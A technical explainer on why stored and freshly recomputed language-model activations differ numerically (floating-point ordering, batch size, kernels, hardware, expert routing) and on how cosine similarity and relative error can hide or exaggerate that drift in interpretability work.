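# Stored activations and fresh forward passes: measuring numerical drift and judging whether it changes interpretability findings

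## What is stored, what is recomputed, and why the numbers can differ

A language model is a neural network that turns text into lists of numbers, transforms them layer by layer, and ends with a score for every word or word piece that could come next. The intermediate lists are its activations, or hidden states. Interpretability researchers try to find out how the model works inside by training small classifiers to detect a property in activations, breaking activations down into simpler parts, or overwriting them to see how the model's behaviour changes. Running a large model is expensive, so a team often runs it once, saves the activations and analyses them later. Running the same model on the same text again usually produces slightly different numbers.

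A stored activation is one saved during an earlier run for later analysis. A fresh forward pass runs the same model on the same text again. Drift is the numerical difference between the stored and recomputed activations, and it need not have a consistent direction.

### From a sentence to a score for the next word

A toy model called tiny-stories-1M processes the unfinished sentence "Why did the chicken cross the" in an example from *transformer_lens.ActivationCache*, a manual page for the interpretability library TransformerLens. The software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The six words become seven tokens because the library adds a start marker at the front. The model looks up a list of 64 numbers for each token and passes the seven lists through eight layers. Each layer adds to every list through attention, which brings in information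 from earlier tokens, and through another step that handles each token alone. An activation is the list that a given layer holds for a given token. Research models have much longer lists, with 4,096 numbers per token in Llama-3.1-8B, a model that recurs in the studies below.

A forward pass is one complete run through the model's layers. It produces logits, the raw scores for the next token, one for each of the 50,257 entries in the toy model's vocabulary. If we read off scores layer by layer, as in the manual, the token of interest, " road", starts in 4,443rd place and finishes seventh. Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest logit, so the toy model would probably write something else. A larger model would very likely write " road", and we assume from here on that it does.

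To continue, the model needs " road" as input. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) divides the work into two phases. Prefill processes the prompt, here all seven tokens in one call. Decode then processes the generated tokens one at a time, starting with " road", and outputs a new token after each. For each new token, attention needs two further lists from every earlier token at every layer, a key and a value. The software saves these in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them at each step.

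Generating with the cache and generating without it can produce different numbers, although the two are mathematically equivalent and engineers have generally assumed that their results match. Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) point out in *The Illusion of Equivalence* that the two methods add numbers in different orders, and on a computer the order of addition can change the sum.

### Why researchers save activations

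Cost is the main reason to store activations, especially for training sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second, shallow network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, in the hope that single directions match recognisable concepts. Training one takes billions of activations. For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 sparse autoencoders on Google's Gemma 2 models and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations, or some 22 million gigabytes. They calculated that storing the files for 10 to 100 days typically costs at least ten times less than generating the activations again. Saving the activations also let them retrain an autoencoder with new settings whenever they wished.

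Limited disk space can favor recomputing activations over storing them. For *Llama Scope* (2024), a similar collection for Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers estimated that text takes 2 bytes per token and activations take 8 kilobytes, a 4,096-fold increase, so they generated activations on the fly. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, instead save a smaller set of activations and train on it many times. They held the length of training fixed and varied the number of distinct activations. Quality rose quickly at first and then levelled off, so they could cut storage by a factor of 8 to 64 with negligible loss. At the upper end, training went through the same 20 million activations 64 times, including their rounding errors, which a fresh run of the model may not reproduce.

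A probe is a small classifier that reads a property, such as deception or a dangerous request, from activations. Developers usually train it on stored activations and then attach it to a running model. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, describes the resulting mismatch between the training activations, which come from one configuration, and the live ones, which come from whatever number format and workload the serving system has at that moment.

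Stored activations also serve as a record for audits. Khatri reran an entire probe experiment from scratch on the saved files, and all 7,776 accuracy figures matched exactly. Because the activations stayed fixed, the check tested only the probe training. If Khatri had also recomputed the activations, a changed figure could have come from either the forward passes or the probe training.

### Vectors, caches and plain text

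When a researcher mentions a "snapshot" of a model's state, the word may refer to vectors on disk, to a saved KV cache, or merely to saved text. They differ enormously in size and in what a later user has to compute again. Here is the seven-token example in Llama-3.1-8B, at two bytes per number:

| Saved object | Approximate size | What a later user must recompute |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors from one layer | 56 KiB | Nothing to analyse that layer; a full pass to study other layers or continue the text |
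| KV cache for all layers | 896 KiB | Only the new tokens to continue the text; a full pass to get the old activations |
| Text alone | 29 bytes (one per character) | Everything |

The cache figure follows from Li and colleagues' formula: 2 (one key, one value) × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number, here 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 7 × 2. The cache grows in proportion to the number of tokens, and a 70-billion-parameter model with a 128,000-token prompt needs about 40 GiB for it. Serving systems used to delete the cache as soon as a request ended, but Li and colleagues describe a shift towards keeping it across requests and moving it between machines.

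Re-feeding, which means giving saved text back to the model as a new prompt, does not reliably reproduce the model's earlier state bit for bit. Many researchers nevertheless treat the text as sufficient, and it takes little storage. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, quotes this premise from VinePPO, a method for training reasoning models: one can "reset directly to any intermediate state simply by re-feeding the partial context." The numbers can differ because decode computes the keys and values for generated text one token at a time, while prefill computes them all together when the text is re-fed. In Matteson's tests on three models, re-feeding reproduced the probability of the next token exactly in only 2.6 to 5.7% of cases, against 61 to 94% when the software resumed from the cache.

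Some systems combine storage and recomputation. *KV-LTM* (2026), a design for the long-term memory of personal assistants, keeps a cache for each past session together with the session's text. It checks the text against a stored digest, a short fingerprint of the file, and can rebuild an invalid or deleted cache from the verified text. The rebuilt cache may still differ from the old one in its last digits, because the digest verifies only the text.

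### Three number formats and one sum

Computers represent activations as floating-point numbers, a binary version of scientific notation. Each number has a sign, an exponent that sets its scale, and a fraction that sets its digits.

| Format | Exponent bits | Stored fraction bits | Largest number | Gap between neighbours just above 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 0.00003 |
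| fp16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.25 |
| bf16 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 2 |

In a floating-point format, the exponent bits determine the range and the fraction bits determine the precision. According to Nicholas Higham's *what is bfloat16 arithmetic* (2020), bf16 covers the same range as fp32 in half as many bits, but has only about three decimal digits of precision, compared with eight for fp32. fp16 is more precise than bf16 but has a smaller range. Khatri found that Gemma-3-4B produces activations too large for fp16. At three of the four depths in the study, every stored fp16 value was "not a number", the code for an undefined result.

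The gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers doubles at each power of two. With p stored fraction bits, the numbers from 2^k up to 2^(k+1) are 2^(k−p) apart. For bf16, p is 7, so the numbers from 256 (2^8) to 512 are 2 apart. bf16 can therefore represent 256 and 258 but not 257.

Adding 256, 1 and 1 in bf16 gives different results depending on the order. Working from the left, the exact sum of 256 and 1 is 257, which lies halfway between the neighbouring bf16 values 256 and 258. The usual rule rounds a tie to the neighbour whose last bit is zero, here 256. Eggert (2024), in *wrong constant folding when casting __bf16 to int*, confirmed that the compiler GCC follows this rule, translating 256 and 257 into the same bits. Adding the second 1 gives 256 again. Working from the right, 1 + 1 is 2, and 256 + 2 is 258, which bf16 holds exactly.

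(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) = 258.

Floating-point addition is not associative, so the result can depend on how the numbers are grouped. Using fp32 makes the discrepancies smaller but does not eliminate them. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) add 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in two orders and get different final bits in both fp32 and bf16.

The worked sum exaggerates the error in one respect, because software that multiplies bf16 matrices typically keeps the running total in fp32 and rounds to bf16 only at the end. *Numerical accuracy* (2021), part of the manual for the neural-network library PyTorch, explains this practice. Some graphics processors take shortcuts along the way, however. Keeping the total in fp32 reduces the error, but the final rounding can still magnify a tiny difference. If one order of addition gives a total of 256.99997 and another gives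 257.00003, the first rounds to 256 and the second to 258.

A forward pass contains a great many such sums. In Llama-3.1-8B, a single output of a matrix multiplication may add up 4,096 products or more. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025), Horace He added the same eight numbers in different orders and got 102 different totals, though their true sum is zero. The software splits the work among the processor's many cores in whatever way runs fastest, and the split may depend on the hardware, the software version, or how many other texts the machine is processing at the same time. Software is called batch-invariant if the number of other texts has no effect. PyTorch's developers therefore don't promise bitwise identical results across releases or platforms, or even between an item computed alone and the same item computed in a batch.

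A file's number format doesn't show what precision the model used to compute the saved vectors. Khatri converted all vectors to fp32 before saving them, including those the model had computed in bf16. fp32 can represent every bf16 number exactly, but the conversion doesn't recover the precision lost by computing in bf16, so a file of 32-bit numbers may have only bf16 precision.

### How far apart, and does any conclusion change?

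When stored and recomputed activations differ slightly, the size of the difference and whether it changes any conclusion are separate questions. In Khatri's tests on Gemma, changing only the batch size shifted bf16 activations slightly more than switching from fp32 to bf16 did. But across 1,392 comparisons on prompts in three models, no probe's accuracy changed by more than 0.47 percentage points.

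A tiny difference between two tokens' probabilities can also determine the output. Yuan and colleagues show two runs of one model on the same question. In the first, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the second, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token however small its lead, so the two answers diverged from that word on.

Khatri sorts such cases into three kinds by their consequences. A benign perturbation changes the activations but no decision. A behaviourally consequential one changes a discrete choice, such as the next token, and therefore all the later input to the model. A validity failure occurs when the format cannot represent the activations, as with Gemma in fp16. This last kind is an error to fix, and distances measured between the affected activations are meaningless.

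### Rereading a text and generating it again

The answer to the second question depends almost entirely on whether both runs process the same tokens. If the same model, with the same settings, processes "Why did the chicken cross the" twice, any difference between the activations at the final "the" is due to rounding. If the model instead continues the sentence twice, one run may produce " road" and the other " street". The activations at that token then come from different texts, so they would differ even if the arithmetic were exact.

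Small numerical differences can change the text a model generates. Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Khatri compared pairs of runs at different batch sizes on thousands of short texts. In bf16, the first generated token differed in 2.1% of pairs, and the twentieth differed in a quarter of them. In fp32, no pairs diverged.

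Probe verdicts changed far more often when the text itself differed between runs. On prompts, where both runs read the same words, 0.076% of individual verdicts changed. On generated texts, the figure was 0.12 to 0.15% when the tokens agreed at every position checked, and 12.9% when they had diverged. These results cover only three fairly small models and two classification tasks, but the gap is roughly a hundredfold, large enough that diverged tokens are clearly the first thing to check for when verdicts change.

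A saved transcript fed back as a prompt counts as fixed text, even though a model generated it, because the tokens are the same and only their processing has changed, from decode to prefill. Anything the model writes after that is new text. Distinguishing fixed text from new text requires a record of the tokens, which is not always stored with the vectors. Khatri had not logged the generated tokens and had to recover them from the stored logits, which worked because greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest logit. The logits covered only the first, fifth, tenth and twentieth positions, so two runs that differed only between those positions would have looked identical.

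## Where two runs on the same text come apart

When two runs use the same weights and tokens but produce different activations, the software has almost always added the same numbers in a different order or rounded them at a different point. Many settings can cause this, and starting with the ones that change most often saves time.

### Batch size

A batch is the set of texts that a model processes in one call. Its size often varies unintentionally. A serving system fills its batches with whatever requests arrive, and even a script that runs 1,000 texts in batches of 16 ends with a batch of 8.

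The other texts in a batch affect a text's results because of how a graphics processor (GPU) divides its work. A kernel, the small program that carries out one operation on the GPU, runs fastest when all the GPU's cores are busy. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) used an H100 with 114 cores.

Normalisation is the simplest case. Most current language models rescale each activation by its root-mean-square size, which in Llama-3.1-8B means adding up 4,096 squares per token. As Thinking Machines explains, when a kernel has plenty of tokens, it assigns each token to one core, which adds all of that token's squares. With fewer tokens than cores, this would leave some cores idle, so a fast kernel splits each token's sum among several cores and then combines their partial sums.

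Adding the four numbers 16,777,216 (2²⁴), 1, 1 and 1 in fp32 can give different totals depending on how the work is split between cores. Just above 2²⁴, neighbouring fp32 values are 2 apart. If one core starts from 16,777,216 and adds 1 three times, each addition lands halfway between two fp32 values and rounds down, so the total stays at 16,777,216. If two cores share the work, the first adds 16,777,216 and 1 and gets 16,777,216, the second adds 1 and 1 and gets 2, and the total is 16,777,218. The two totals differ by about one part in eight million.

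A matrix-multiplication kernel divides the grid of outputs into tiles, and one core normally computes all the sums in a tile. A grid of 1,024 by 1,024 outputs contains only 64 tiles of 128 by 128, too few to occupy a large GPU, so the kernel may split each sum into parts, a method called split-K. The batch size can also determine which instructions the kernel uses on the GPU's tensor cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers at once. Different instructions may add numbers in different orders. For a single row, the fastest kernels usually don't use tensor cores.

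Horace He of Thinking Machines multiplied one row by a large matrix, once alone and once as the first of 2,048 rows. The two results differed by as much as 1,669. The test exaggerates the effect because it adds positive and negative products as large as about a million. These largely cancel, so the rounding errors are large relative to the sum.

Attention adds up contributions from earlier tokens, so the length of the text and the number of texts both affect how a kernel divides the work. When one new token attends to 1,000 earlier ones, the kernel may give four cores 250 tokens each. In a large batch, the other texts keep the remaining cores busy, so one core can handle all 1,000.

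Changing the batch size does not always change the order in which kernels add numbers. In Khatri's fp32 runs, at least 99.9% of the prompt activations of Llama and Qwen were bitwise identical at batch sizes 4, 8 and 16, evidently because the kernels for those shapes add in the same order. Gemma, which ran on a different GPU, showed tiny differences. A text's position in the batch matters less than the batch size. Gond and colleagues list the standard kernels for matrix multiplication and normalisation as position-invariant, so at a fixed batch size a text gets the same result at any position. Shuffling a dataset is therefore usually harmless on a single GPU, but a last batch of a different size may change the results.

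### Why an identical call usually gives identical bits

An older explanation is that the differences come from timing. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, and if each thread adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, the order of addition depends on the order in which the threads finish. This operation, called an atomic add, guarantees that every contribution is counted but doesn't fix the order. Yuan and colleagues gave this explanation in June 2025, writing that thread scheduling determines the order of summation.

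In September 2025 Thinking Machines objected that if timing caused the variation, repeating a multiplication on the same data should give varying results. Horace He multiplied the same bf16 matrices 1,000 times, and every result was bitwise identical. A language model's forward pass normally contains no atomic adds, he argues, because there are usually enough tokens to give each core whole sums, and kernels that do split a sum can combine the parts in a fixed order. On his account, the variation comes from the batch size. Users of a shared server can't see how many other people are sending requests, so an answer that depends on the batch size looks random to them. An experiment supports his argument. The 1,000 answers about Feynman had come in 80 versions, but they were all identical when the kernels added in the same order at every batch size.

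Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*. They worked out the order in which cuBLAS, Nvidia's closed-source library for matrix multiplication, adds its numbers. They placed three values in a row of zeros: a tiny number, then 1,024 and −1,024. If all three fall in the same part of a split sum, the tiny number is lost to rounding when it is added to 1,024, and the total is zero. If the large pair falls wholly in a later part, it cancels there and the tiny number survives. By moving the pair along a sum of 576 products, they found that cuBLAS split it into three parts of 192. They then wrote kernels that follow the same order and compared them with cuBLAS on 110,813 random matrix shapes, with ten sets of inputs each. Every result matched bit for bit, except on 60 shapes where a bug makes cuBLAS drop part of the sum.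 Their fixed-order kernels could not have matched so consistently if thread timing had decided the order in cuBLAS.

Some researchers still attribute the varying order of addition in split-K to timing. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) says the order varies with thread scheduling, and *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) calls the classic version a race. The timing explanation is correct for kernels that merge the partial sums with atomic adds. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) describes such operations as a real source of variation that is uncommon in forward passes. The project page for *Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, June 2025) now attributes the changing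 order to the problem's shape, the tile size and the number of cores.

PyTorch's deterministic mode replaces operations known to vary between identical calls. It does not make results independent of batch size, as Khatri notes, so two runs that use it can still differ if their batch sizes do. A better first step in finding the cause is to make the same call twice in the same process. If the results match, the cause is something that differs between the original runs. If they do not, one of the kernels is nondeterministic.

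### How a difference in the last digit becomes a bf16 step

Adding the same numbers in a different order may change only the last digit or two of an fp32 running total, but rounding the output to bf16 can turn that into a full bf16 step, as with the two totals near 257 in the earlier example. Because fp32 has 16 more fraction bits, one bf16 step spans 2¹⁶, or 65,536, fp32 steps, so two totals that differ by a few fp32 steps usually round to the same bf16 number. They end up a full bf16 step apart, or 0.4 to 0.8% of the value, only if the halfway point between two bf16 numbers lies between them.

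If totals are spread evenly between bf16 values, two totals that differ by 16 fp32 steps will fall on opposite sides of a halfway point with probability 16/65,536, or 1 in 4,096, so we would expect about one of the 4,096 numbers in a Llama-3.1-8B activation to change.

That one change then spreads, because the next matrix multiplication uses every number in the activation to compute each output. If all the numbers are of similar size, a single bf16 step in one of them shifts each output by roughly a thousand fp32 steps. At the next rounding, dozens of numbers change. After a few more multiplications, most of the numbers have changed, and the two runs in effect have separate sets of rounding errors.

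Khatri's measurements are consistent with this. The 16-bit activations from two batch sizes typically differed by two to four representable steps per number. Activations from batch sizes 4 and 16 differed no more than those from 4 and 8, as expected if each batch size produces its own set of rounding errors. From the third layer onwards, the relative difference grew by a median of only 1% per layer.

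*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) reports that the absolute distance between bf16 and fp16 activations in TinyLlama-1.1B grew roughly linearly over 22 layers, from 0.002 to 0.92. Both this finding and Khatri's apparently opposite one can be true, because Khatri divides the distance by the length of the activation, which usually increases with depth as each layer adds to the activation.

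### Prefill, decode and padding

Prefill processes the whole text at once and decode processes one token at a time, so the kernels receive inputs of different shapes even when the batch holds a single text. In an example from Thinking Machines, an attention kernel processes tokens in blocks of 32, with 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. If the kernel handles the two groups separately, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. With an empty cache, the same 128 tokens fill exactly four blocks. The partial sums differ, so the result may differ too. This can also happen when a server splits a long prompt into chunks or reuses the cached beginning of an earlier prompt.

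Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recency Is the Wrong Axis*, checked whether Ouro-1.4B gave the same results when it processed a block of tokens together as when it processed them one by one. Ouro-1.4B is a "looped" model, which passes each token through the same layers several times. The check failed in all 16 cases in bf16, on each of two GPU models, but passed in all 16 in fp32. A cache-handling error would probably have shown up in both formats, so rounding is the more likely cause.

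Padding also changes the shape. The software fills up the shorter texts in a batch with dummy tokens, which the model ignores but the kernels still process. A sentence may therefore get slightly different activations if it shares a batch with a 40-token text in one run and a 400-token text in another. Padding on the left also shifts the sentence relative to the block boundaries in attention. Khatri avoided the problem by padding every text to 128 tokens. *CoRun* (2026) uses software that pads each batch to a fixed shape so that the kernels keep the same order of addition.

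### Attention backends and the GH200 exception

PyTorch has several backends that implement the same attention formula. By default, it chooses one based on the hardware, number format and padding mask. Each backend groups the earlier tokens differently when summing over them, so a software upgrade that changes which backend is selected can change the activations even if the script stays the same.

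Identical calls can also produce different bits on some backends. Lu and colleagues ran the same call twice in one process on an Nvidia GH200, a recent data-centre machine, and the results matched bitwise at only 30% of positions. They also compared the next-token predictions using KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The divergence between the two runs was about two thirds of that between a bf16 run and an fp32 run.

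PyTorch's deterministic mode did not help. They traced the fault to the attention backend from cuDNN 9.24, Nvidia's neural-network library. Once they disabled that backend, every position matched, even across processes and machines, and the model ran no slower.

The finding covers only the GH200 systems the researchers tested. They identified the faulty backend but not the mechanism inside it, so the result does not show whether thread timing was to blame. Also, after one backend is disabled, PyTorch can still select any of the others. Still, the finding is a clear counterexample to the assumption that a forward pass on current hardware always repeats exactly. Running the same call twice is a quick way to check whether it does.

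### Compilation, GPU model and number of GPUs

A compiler such as PyTorch's torch.compile merges several operations into one kernel. A value that would have been rounded to bf16 between two operations may then stay in fp32. The compiler may also fuse a multiplication and an addition into one instruction, which rounds once instead of twice.

Many compilers also use an autotuner, which times several versions of a kernel and keeps the fastest. Cooper and colleagues ran the same search on three GPU models, and it selected the same version on all three GPUs for only 3 of 9 matrix shapes. When they repeated the search on a single GPU, the choice changed for 1 of the 9 because the leading versions were almost equally fast. Restarting an unchanged program on the same machine can therefore change the activations. Yang and colleagues point out that a new driver can also change them, because the driver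 sometimes does the last stage of compilation.

Moving to another GPU model usually changes the result, even in fp32. Cooper and colleagues ran fp32 matrix multiplications of seven shapes on an A100, an L40S and an H100, and no shape gave identical results on all three. When results differed between two GPUs, 88 to 99% of the outputs were different, by at most five parts in a million of the output's scale. Two GPUs gave identical results only when cuBLAS happened to select the same kernel on both.

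A multiplication labelled fp32 may also run in TF32, a faster mode that cuts the inputs to 10 fraction bits. Two runs labelled fp32 can then differ by much more than fp32 rounding, so this setting is worth checking before attributing the difference to hardware.

Cooper and colleagues traced one of their apparent hardware effects to the prompt text. The standard prompt template for Llama-3.2 inserts the current date. In test series that ran past midnight, the date change alone caused up to 37.6% of prompts to diverge between GPUs, until the team held the date constant.

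Another source of drift is tensor parallelism, which divides each layer among several GPUs when a model is too large for one. Zhang and colleagues explain that some of a layer's matrices can be divided by output, so each GPU computes complete sums in the usual order. Others have to be divided so that each sum is split among the GPUs, which then combine their partial totals. With 4,096 products, two GPUs add 2,048 each and four GPUs add 1,024 each. Batch-invariant kernels cannot prevent this, because the number of GPUs determines where each sum is split. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same prompts on 1, 2, 4 and 8 GPUs, they got different outputs each time. Placing whole layers on different GPUs does not cause this drift, because no sum is split between GPUs.

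The method of combining the totals also matters. According to Gond and colleagues, the common ring method adds them in an order that depends on a text's position in the batch, so shuffling a dataset can change the activations when a model runs on several GPUs. A tree method with fixed settings avoids this.

### The format of the saved file

Saving activations in another format can also change their values. Saving fp32 activations as bf16 rounds each number to the nearest bf16 value, which changes it by at most 0.4%. An fp16 file holds bf16 numbers of ordinary size exactly, but very large ones become infinity. Because the conversion always rounds the same number in the same way, a researcher can allow for it by converting the fresh activations to the file's format before comparing.

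### Near-ties between experts

In the models discussed so far, a small change in a layer's input normally makes a small change in its output, but in mixture-of-experts models it can also change which parts of a layer run. Each expert layer contains many alternative sub-networks, called experts. A router scores the experts for every token, and the layer runs only the top few, for example 8 out of 128. If the eighth and ninth experts have almost the same score, a rounding difference can swap them, so the layer runs the ninth expert instead of the eighth.

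Such near-ties are common. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) reports the gap between the last expert chosen and the first one rejected in two models, OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The median gap was 0.047 to 0.078, and 62 to 79% of decisions had a gap below 0.1. The routers ran in bf16, where neighbouring values between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart, so a single rounding step could reverse a typical decision when the scores are in that range.

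Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured how often identical text is routed to different experts. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems in SGLang, a program for running models, and then fed the same tokens through Megatron, a program for training them. About 10% of routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. Huang (2026), in *Prefetch-Steered Routing*, compared two implementations of OLMoE and found that they routed tokens to different experts in 4.75% of cases, counting each token at each layer as one case. Both studies compared different software, so changing only the batch size may cause fewer differences.

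Ma and colleagues also tested whether the expert swaps affect predictions. The KL divergence between the two programs' predictions was 0.0015 for the mixture-of-experts model and 0.00064 for Qwen3-8B, which has no experts. When they made Megatron use the experts that SGLang had recorded, the mixture-of-experts model's divergence fell to 0.00075. The swaps therefore accounted for nearly nine tenths of its excess over Qwen3-8B.

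Drift in stored activations can be very uneven, because some tokens differ only by rounding while others switch experts and change visibly. The size of this change is somewhat limited, since the swapped expert is the lowest-scoring of those chosen and usually has the least weight in the layer's output. Saving the router's choices with the activations makes it possible to identify which tokens switched experts.

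### What to check, and how to hold it fixed

| Source | What triggers it | How to hold it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | A busier server, a new setting or a short last batch | Use the same batch size in both runs and fill up the last batch |
| Unstable kernel | Atomic adds or a faulty backend; the same call gives different bits twice | Try deterministic mode, then disable backends one at a time |
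| Prefill or decode | Activations saved during generation and recomputed in one call; chunked prompts; reused caches | Process the tokens in the same pieces as in the first run |
| Padding | A different longest text in the batch | Pad every text to one fixed length, on the same side |
| Attention backend | A software upgrade, or automatic selection | Name the backend in the script and record its version |
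| Compilation | Merged operations, a new autotuning search or a new driver | Turn compilation off or save the tuned choices; keep software and driver versions fixed |
| GPU model | A different machine, or TF32 on one side only | Use the same GPU model and the same TF32 setting |
| Tensor parallelism | A different number of GPUs sharing each layer | Keep the number of GPUs and the method of combining totals |
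| File format | Saving in a coarser or narrower format than the model used | Convert the fresh activations in the same way before comparing |
| Expert routing | A near-tie between experts, tipped by any of the above | Save the router's choices and reuse them in the fresh pass |

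## Measuring the difference: cosine similarity, relative error and their blind spots

Once a stored activation and its fresh counterpart are side by side, the difference between them needs a number. Each activation is a list of several thousand numbers, its coordinates, and can be treated as a vector, an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as the list has coordinates. The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. Two measures describe how far a fresh vector b lies from a stored vector a:

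cosine similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

relative error = ‖b − a‖ / ‖a‖

Here ‖a‖ is the length of a, and a · b is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Relative error is the length of the difference between the vectors divided by the length of the stored vector.

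If a stored vector is (3, 4) and the fresh one is (3.04, 3.97), their difference is (0.04, −0.03). The difference has length 0.05 and the stored vector has length 5, so the relative error is 1%. The cosine similarity is 0.99995, only 0.00005 below its maximum of 1.

### Why small errors vanish from the cosine

In this example the difference is perpendicular to the stored vector, so the two vectors and the difference form a right-angled triangle. If the stored vector has length 1 and the error has length e, the fresh vector is the hypotenuse, with length √(1 + e²). The cosine is the adjacent side divided by the hypotenuse:

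cosine = 1 / √(1 + e²) ≈ 1 − e²/2 when e is small.

The cosine's distance from 1 depends on the square of the error, so an error ten times smaller brings the cosine a hundred times closer to 1. Assuming a perpendicular error is mild because, in 4,096 dimensions, an error in a random direction has on average only 1/4,096 of its squared length along the activation.

| Relative error | Cosine similarity | Cosine to two decimals |
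|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9999995 | 1.00 |
| 0.5% | 0.99999 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.99995 | 1.00 |
| 4.5% | 0.999 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.995 | 1.00 |
| 14% | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A cosine of "1.00" is therefore compatible with any error up to about 10%. Ordinary rounding noise, at around 1% in bf16 and far less in the finer formats, falls within that range, as do some differences much too large to come from rounding. Khatri's threshold for spotting runs that were processing different tokens was a relative error of 10% after the third layer, which is about the largest error that a cosine rounded to two decimals can hide.

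An error along the vector changes only its length, which doesn't affect the cosine. If a bug doubled every number in the fresh activations, the cosine would be exactly 1 and the relative error 100%. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, recommends pairing every statistic that ignores scale with one that responds to it. The paper also shows that cosines between estimated directions, rather than single activations, have sampling noise.

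Relative error can be estimated without storing the whole vector. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) project each activation onto a few random directions, between 2 and 32 in their main comparisons, and save only the results as a fingerprint. They measure the plain distance between the stored and recomputed fingerprints. Random projections roughly preserve distances, so this distance estimates the full difference using a small fraction of the storage.

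### Computing the cosine in enough precision

A cosine this close to 1 needs many digits, and the activations' number format may have too few. Just below 1, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.004 apart, so a cosine computed in bf16 rounds to exactly 1 whenever the true value is above about 0.998. This hides relative errors of up to 6%. In fp16 the gap is about 0.0005, which hides errors of up to 2.2%. Even in fp32, an error below roughly 0.02% doesn't change the computed cosine, and rounding in the long sums can push the result slightly above the true maximum of 1.

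A vector's length can also overflow in fp16. The square of 256 is 65,536, just above the format's largest finite number, so a single coordinate of that size can make the computed length infinite.

A calculation labelled fp32 may not run at full fp32 precision on a GPU. Cooper and colleagues note that fp32 products typically run in TF32. TF32's rounding leaves raw bf16 activations unchanged but alters vectors that a script has already centred or scaled to length 1.

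It is safest to convert both vectors to 64-bit numbers before multiplying anything. Relative error is less sensitive to rounding because its calculation starts with a subtraction. Subtracting two floating-point numbers within a factor of two of each other is exact, so rounding doesn't erase the small difference between them, as it can when cosine similarity is close to 1.

### When one coordinate outweighs the rest

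A more serious problem is that both measures can depend almost entirely on a few coordinates. Imagine an activation with one coordinate at 1,000 and 4,095 others that vary around zero with a variance of 1. Now replace all 4,095 with fresh random values that have nothing to do with the old ones. The large coordinate contributes 1,000,000 to a · b, and the unrelated ones contribute roughly nothing, because their products are as often negative as positive. The squared length of each vector is about 1,000,000 + 4,095. The cosine is therefore

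1,000,000 / 1,004,095 ≈ 0.996.

Almost all the information in the vector is gone, yet the cosine similarity still rounds to 1.00. The relative error is only 9%, so it is little better at revealing the loss. Without the large coordinate, the cosine similarity of the remaining 4,095 coordinates is close to 0 and their relative error is about 141%.

The large coordinate can also make nearly identical activations look different. At 1,000, neighbouring bf16 numbers are 4 apart. If rounding moves that coordinate to 1,004 and every other coordinate matches exactly, the relative error is 0.4%, close to the typical drift in one of Khatri's models. The cosine similarity hardly changes, because the error is almost parallel to the vector.

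Real models contain such coordinates. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes a handful of them, hundreds or thousands of times the typical size, in every model examined so far. They are concentrated at a single token position and change little from one input to the next. The literature calls them "massive activations", a term for single numbers rather than whole vectors. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a common definition, which requires a magnitude above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median.

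How much these large coordinates distort a comparison depends on the model. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that the largest coordinates in Qwen2.5-1.5B reach about 8,000, but those in Llama-3-8B reach only 30 to 40, in its final layers. If the example above used 40 instead of 1,000, replacing the other coordinates would cut the cosine to 0.28, an obvious drop. It is therefore worth computing each measure with and without the few largest coordinates, and keeping the positions where they occur separate from the others.

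### Centring, scaling and a constant added to every neuron

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured how much each coordinate contributes to the cosine. Since a · b is a sum over coordinates, the cosine splits into one term per coordinate. They averaged these terms over 500,000 random pairs of tokens in four older language models, GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, whose activation vectors each have 768 coordinates. One to five coordinates dominated the cosine in the later layers of every model. In two layers of XLNet, one coordinate accounted for at least 99% of the average cosine.

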